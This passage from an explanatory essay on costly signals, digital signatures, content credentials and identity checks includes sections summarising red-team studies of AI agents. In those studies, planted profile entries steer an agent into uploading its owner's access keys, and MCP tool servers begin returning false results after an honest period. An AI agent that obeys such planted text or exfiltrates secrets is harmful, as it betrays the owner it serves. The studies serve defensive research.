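At a cost of 150, impostors stay away and the sign separates the two groups. At 40 they buy it too, and it no longer separates anyone, although it still costs them twice as much as it costs honest senders. The sign works only if

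cost to honest senders < value of acceptance < cost to impostors

Any of the three numbers can change. If acceptance becomes worth 200, an impostor who pays 150 gains 50. An impostor who can use one fake for ten frauds pays only 15 for each. Technology can also lower the cost. For example, software can now use a recording to produce a convincing imitation of a voice, which once took a skilled mimic.

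A sign that is hard to produce doesn't separate honest developers from attackers if it is equally hard for both. SourceRank's requirement that a package be six months old makes both wait the same amount of time. The requirement helps only if attackers are less patient or if someone is likely to catch them while they wait.

### When people respond to the published rule

Computer scientists study a similar problem under the name "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads.

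Their model is a game in which a player called Jury publishes a classifier f, and a player called Contestant then changes an input from x to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y)

where f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Acceptance therefore gains a rejected Contestant 2, so Contestant changes the input only if that costs less than 2. Jury wants the verdict to be right about the original x. It can plan for the changes because it knows what they cost.

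Suppose a school wants to admit applicants whose true score is above 50. Raising a score by one point takes 10 units of effort, and a place is worth 100 units of effort to each applicant, so nobody will raise their score by 10 points or more. If the school publishes a threshold of 50, everyone who started above 40 can get in. If it publishes 60, only those who started above 50 will get in, so every decision is correct.

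The higher threshold imposes a cost on good applicants, which *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) calls the social burden. If their true scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100, a fifth of them start below 60 and pay 50 on average to reach it, so the average cost across all good applicants is 10. Raising the threshold works only because everyone pays the same price per point. If impostors paid 1 per point instead of 10, they could climb by almost 100 points, and a threshold that kept them out would exclude nearly everyone else.

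*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) shows that a designer who knows exactly how each person will respond can, in principle, adjust the rule without losing any accuracy. Designers rarely know that much, and they also have to learn the rule from examples. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that people's responses can make a learnable family of rules unlearnable, even when the costs of responding are very simple.

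Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed spammers would be especially reluctant to make changes that defeat their purpose, such as removing a link to malware. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers made few changes and the estimates of their reluctance were only roughly right. Hardt and colleagues don't consider keeping the classifier secret a robust alternative.

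### How a digital signature works

A digital signature costs its owner almost nothing to make and is infeasible for anyone else to forge. It relies on two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing and checking a file takes five steps:

1. The signer's software computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file.
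2. It combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and attaches this to the file.
3. The recipient's software computes the hash of the file it received.
4. It uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash.
5. It checks a certificate, in which an authority that the recipient already trusts has signed a statement of who owns the public key. It should also check that the certificate hasn't expired and that the authority hasn't revoked it.

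This example of RSA, a widely used method, uses very small numbers. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash of a file is 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The recipient computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the file so that its hash was 5, the check would fail.

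Anyone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real keys use a number with more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor numbers of that size on ordinary computers. Real systems also process the hash further before signing, to prevent attacks that would work on this toy version.

An impostor without the private key has practically no chance of passing a signature check, however many genuine signatures they have seen. But this only helps if the software verifies the signature, and the malware classifiers that looked for certificate bytes never did.

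### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't show that the content is true or harmless, or that the key's owner signed it. Schnell adds that a signed record of how a document came about may be false or incomplete.

Email authentication verifies only the domain that a message comes from. A sending server can sign its messages, and the receiving server looks up the public key in the internet's directory of domain names to check the signature. DMARC then requires the domain that passed this or a related check to match the one in the "From" field. This stops a stranger from using a bank's address, but a fraudster can register a similar-looking domain and pass every check for it. Attackers also send phishing links through file-sharing services, whose messages are properly authenticated.

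Code signing adds an authority that checks a publisher's identity before issuing a certificate. Attackers can deceive the authority by posing as real companies, as Microsoft has reported, or they can steal a publisher's key. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, installed software with valid signatures from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. Investigators concluded that the attackers had probably stolen the companies' keys. In both kinds of attack, the signature passes the cryptographic check, so a computer that trusts the certificate accepts it as valid.

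### The camera that signed a false photograph

C2PA is a standard for attaching signed records, known as content credentials, to images and other media. The record can list the device that made a file and later edits to it. A camera with its own key can sign a photograph at the moment of capture, before anyone can alter it.

On August 27, 2025, Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6III camera with a service of this kind, which it said would increase the credibility of images. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around it. The camera could combine an existing picture on its memory card with a new exposure, and it signed the result as its own. Horshack combined a picture from a camera without credentials with a black frame. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025), the signed image passed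 a check by a public verification tool.

Horshack first showed only that the camera would sign another camera's photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that in the following weeks he got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated one, not a photograph of a screen. The camera's software had signed something it shouldn't have, without Horshack stealing or breaking any key.

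Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued, but neither step fully stopped the problem. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service. The available checking tools could look up whether a certificate had been revoked but didn't by default, so they still accepted Horshack's images. They rejected the images when users turned the check on, and Horshack asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic.

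Revocation also affected honest photographers. Nikon told them that the credentials on any pictures from those weeks were no longer valid as proof of origin.

Even a camera without this flaw can sign a misleading picture. If someone photographs a generated image on a high-quality screen, the signature is valid because the camera did capture that light. Measuring the distance to the subject might reveal the flat screen, but someone could try to imitate that cue too.

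### Challenge and response

A bank can also change the evidence by asking for something the caller couldn't have prepared. Schnell compares this to the Turing test, in which an interrogator chooses each question after hearing the last answer. For a questioning strategy π, let d(π) be the total variation distance between the conversations that genuine callers and impostors would produce. If both are equally common, the smallest possible average error is

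½ (1 − max over π of d(π))

An interrogator who can choose each question based on earlier answers can do at least as well as one who can't, because they can always ignore the answers. They can do much better if some questions reveal differences that don't show up in ordinary conversation.

In the simplest voice challenge, the caller repeats a random phrase. Six random digits give a million possibilities, so a thief with one recording of the customer reading six digits has a one-in-a-million chance of having the right one. But a thief with recordings of all ten digits can join them to produce any sequence, and a thief with software that can speak any text in the customer's voice doesn't need recordings of the digits.

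Real-time voice conversion removes most of the remaining difficulty for an impostor, who hears the phrase and says it while the software changes their voice to the customer's. A fresh answer still rules out a simple replay, but it doesn't show whose voice produced it. The bank could reject slow answers, but this helps only while the software's delay is longer than the normal variation in response time between callers and phone lines.

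Face checks have the same weakness. An app may ask the user to turn their head, or flash colours on the phone's screen and look for their reflection on the skin. A printed photograph fails both tests. Software that animates a face as instructed can pass the first, and can pass the second if it also simulates the changing light. A compromised phone can feed synthetic video directly to the app, so the attacker doesn't have to hold a screen up to the camera. Checking that the video came from a real camera is then as important as checking the face.

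A cryptographic challenge is much harder to answer with synthesis. The bank sends a new random number to the customer's phone, the phone signs it with a private key, and the bank checks the signature. An old response won't work because the number changes each time, and no recording of the customer contains the key. The signature proves that the phone took part, though someone other than the customer may be using it. A fraudster can also start a login and persuade the customer to approve it. To prevent this, the phone has to show what the customer is approving, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, and sign those details along with the number.

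### Checking an agent's identity outside the model

Some language models accepted a user's claim to be their developer after asking technical questions. An AI agent, which uses a language model to act through tools, therefore needs identity checks that the conversation can't affect. The user can log in through ordinary software, and a separate program can approve or refuse each of the agent's actions according to that login's permissions.

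An owner might permit an agent to pay up to £50 to either of two suppliers until Friday. The permission is a signed record with the agent's identifier, the permitted action, the limit and the expiry date. When the agent requests a payment, the payment program checks the record. A web page may mislead the model into requesting a £5,000 payment to a stranger on the owner's behalf, but the program rejects the request because no valid permission covers it. A fraudulent payment of £40 to a permitted supplier would still go through.

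Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a fuller scheme with four parts. An agent controls a cryptographic identifier with a private key, and a signed, time-limited delegation ties the agent's actions to a responsible person. A hash identifies the model the agent is supposed to run, and checks on the agent's behaviour look for signs that someone has replaced that model. The researchers argue that earlier schemes leave the problem of replacement open, because an outside issuer vouches for the model's hash and nothing then checks which model is running.

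A hash identifies a model file exactly, but an agent can report the hash of an approved model while running another. Ramil and colleagues leave out special hardware that could attest to what is running, so that their scheme works on ordinary machines. Detecting a swap therefore depends on the behaviour checks, which are also open to imitation because a substitute model can behave normally until it matters. None of the scheme's four parts prevents an approved model from following a malicious instruction.

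### A trusted address in the owner's profile

An agent's permissions are only as reliable as the records that define them. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer with access to files, email and payments. OpenClaw keeps its memory, working rules and a profile of its owner in text files that the model reads at the start of each session and can change.

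In one test, the researchers got the agent to record the attacker's web address in the owner's profile as a "backup location". In a later session, when asked to copy some access keys to "my backup location", the agent uploaded them to that address. It had refused before the profile was changed. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent still identified the keys as sensitive but now treated the destination as authorised.

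The tests covered 12 harmful outcomes with four models. The table gives results for all changes to the identity files, which hold the owner's profile and the agent's persona and rules. The last column comes from separate runs that began with the false entry already in place.

| Model | Harm with nothing planted | Harm with attempted planting | Agent accepted the false entry | Harm once the entry was in place |
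|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 85.4% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 63.1% | 96.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 33.1% | 65.4% | 60.8% |

The researchers sent the planted text to the agent themselves through a messaging app, so the figures show what happens once the text reaches the agent, but not how often an outsider could get it that far. A note in a file has no record of who suggested it, and a preference such as where to keep backups can't be checked against outside facts.

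Wang and colleagues then told the agents to be cautious about changing the memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. Acceptance of malicious changes fell from 87% to 5% on average, but acceptance of legitimate changes also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%. Some of those legitimate changes might have gone through if an owner had been there to approve them, so the drawback may be extra confirmations rather than lost updates.

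A checklist that the agent had to go through before acting worked better against identity attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cut their success rate from 85.4% to 9.2%. Attacks that planted malicious tools still succeeded 63.8% of the time, partly because programs inside those tools ran without the model reading them. Both defences relied on the model to follow instructions. A program outside the model could instead require the owner to confirm every new destination on a separate screen, and refuse to send access keys anywhere else.

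### Tools that earn trust first

A good record is another sign that an attacker can acquire. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 a published server called postmark-mcp behaved properly through fifteen versions, until an update began secretly sending the messages it handled to an unauthorised address.

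Fifteen honest versions are a costly signal, but they take a patient attacker about as much work as they take an honest developer. Once enough people rely on the tool, betraying them may be worth more than the work of building it. A signature on the malicious update wouldn't have helped users detect the betrayal if the same developer signed every version.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues simulated such betrayals with six models and 360 tasks, including looking up share prices and finding routes. Each server returned honest results r until the model had made a set number of calls, N, and then began to alter them:

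result at call t = r(t) if t < N, and altered r(t) if t ≥ N

The attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which a model received an altered result. The researchers also built a defence called SHIELD, which learns what a server's results look like during the honest period and checks later results against them. SHIELD lowered the attacks' average success rate to 42.7%, with large differences between types of attack.

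| Attack | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Real data about the wrong company, place or project | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Results with their meaning reversed | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Values that drift gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Missing privacy instructions | 90.8% | 43.1% |

Attempts to use the tool to reach secrets outside its task mostly failed even without the defence, and the simplest kind succeeded between 5.3% and 11.4% of the time. Models seem to resist unexpected requests better than false data. The overall average also includes attacks in which the server stopped returning results. These succeeded almost every time, and more caution by the model could not have prevented them.

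The success rates don't establish Rostamzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that the honest period makes the models easier to deceive. A model with no other source for a share price may believe a false one on the first call. Showing how much the honest period added would require a comparison with attacks that start immediately.

SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest results on average. If those errors were independent, a session of 15 calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the defence could change the results slowly enough to keep each step within the normal range.

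Limits on what a tool may do don't depend on its record. An email tool that can contact only the mail server can't send copies elsewhere, whether it is on its first version or its sixteenth. Software can also tie the owner's approval to a hash of the tool, so that any change requires new approval. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite a 2025 flaw in which programming assistants kept trusting a tool's configuration after somebody had altered it. A hash would have revealed that alteration, but it wouldn't reveal a change in what a remote server returns, so the agent needs a second, independent source for important facts.

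### What reliable signs cost

As long as keys are in use, someone has to store them safely, replace them, and revoke them quickly after a theft, and the software that checks them has to look for revocations. An owner who loses a key can no longer prove who they are, but any easy way to replace it also gives impostors a way in.

Credentials can also expose the people who use them. If a camera signs every picture with the same key, anyone can tell that the pictures came from one camera. A photographer who publishes one picture under their own name may then reveal that they also took another they published anonymously. Using a different key for each picture makes the pictures harder to link, but an authority then has to issue many more certificates and may still be able to link the pictures itself.

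Requiring credentials often does the most harm to genuine sources that have none. Suppose 10% of genuine photographs carry a valid credential and no fake does. A newspaper that required one would refuse 90% of genuine photographs. If it instead treated a missing credential as evidence, the odds that a picture was genuine would be multiplied by just 0.9, because most genuine pictures lack one too. If 99% of genuine photographs carried one, a missing credential would divide the odds by 100. Old photographs would still have none, and neither would pictures taken on cheap phones or uploaded to services that strip the record.

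Most organisations therefore also accept unsigned material. A newspaper may accept signed pictures at once and send the rest to a classifier, but a forger will then send unsigned ones. If the classifier accepts 75% of good imitations, a forger who makes good imitations will succeed 75% of the time, the same rate as without signatures.

Unsigned forgeries are easiest to block when a source can promise to sign everything. For email, DMARC lets a domain's owner publish a request that receiving servers reject any message in the domain's name that fails authentication. A bank can make that promise because it controls the servers that send its mail. A newspaper can't expect the same of a witness it has never heard from, whose only evidence may be an unsigned video from a borrowed phone.
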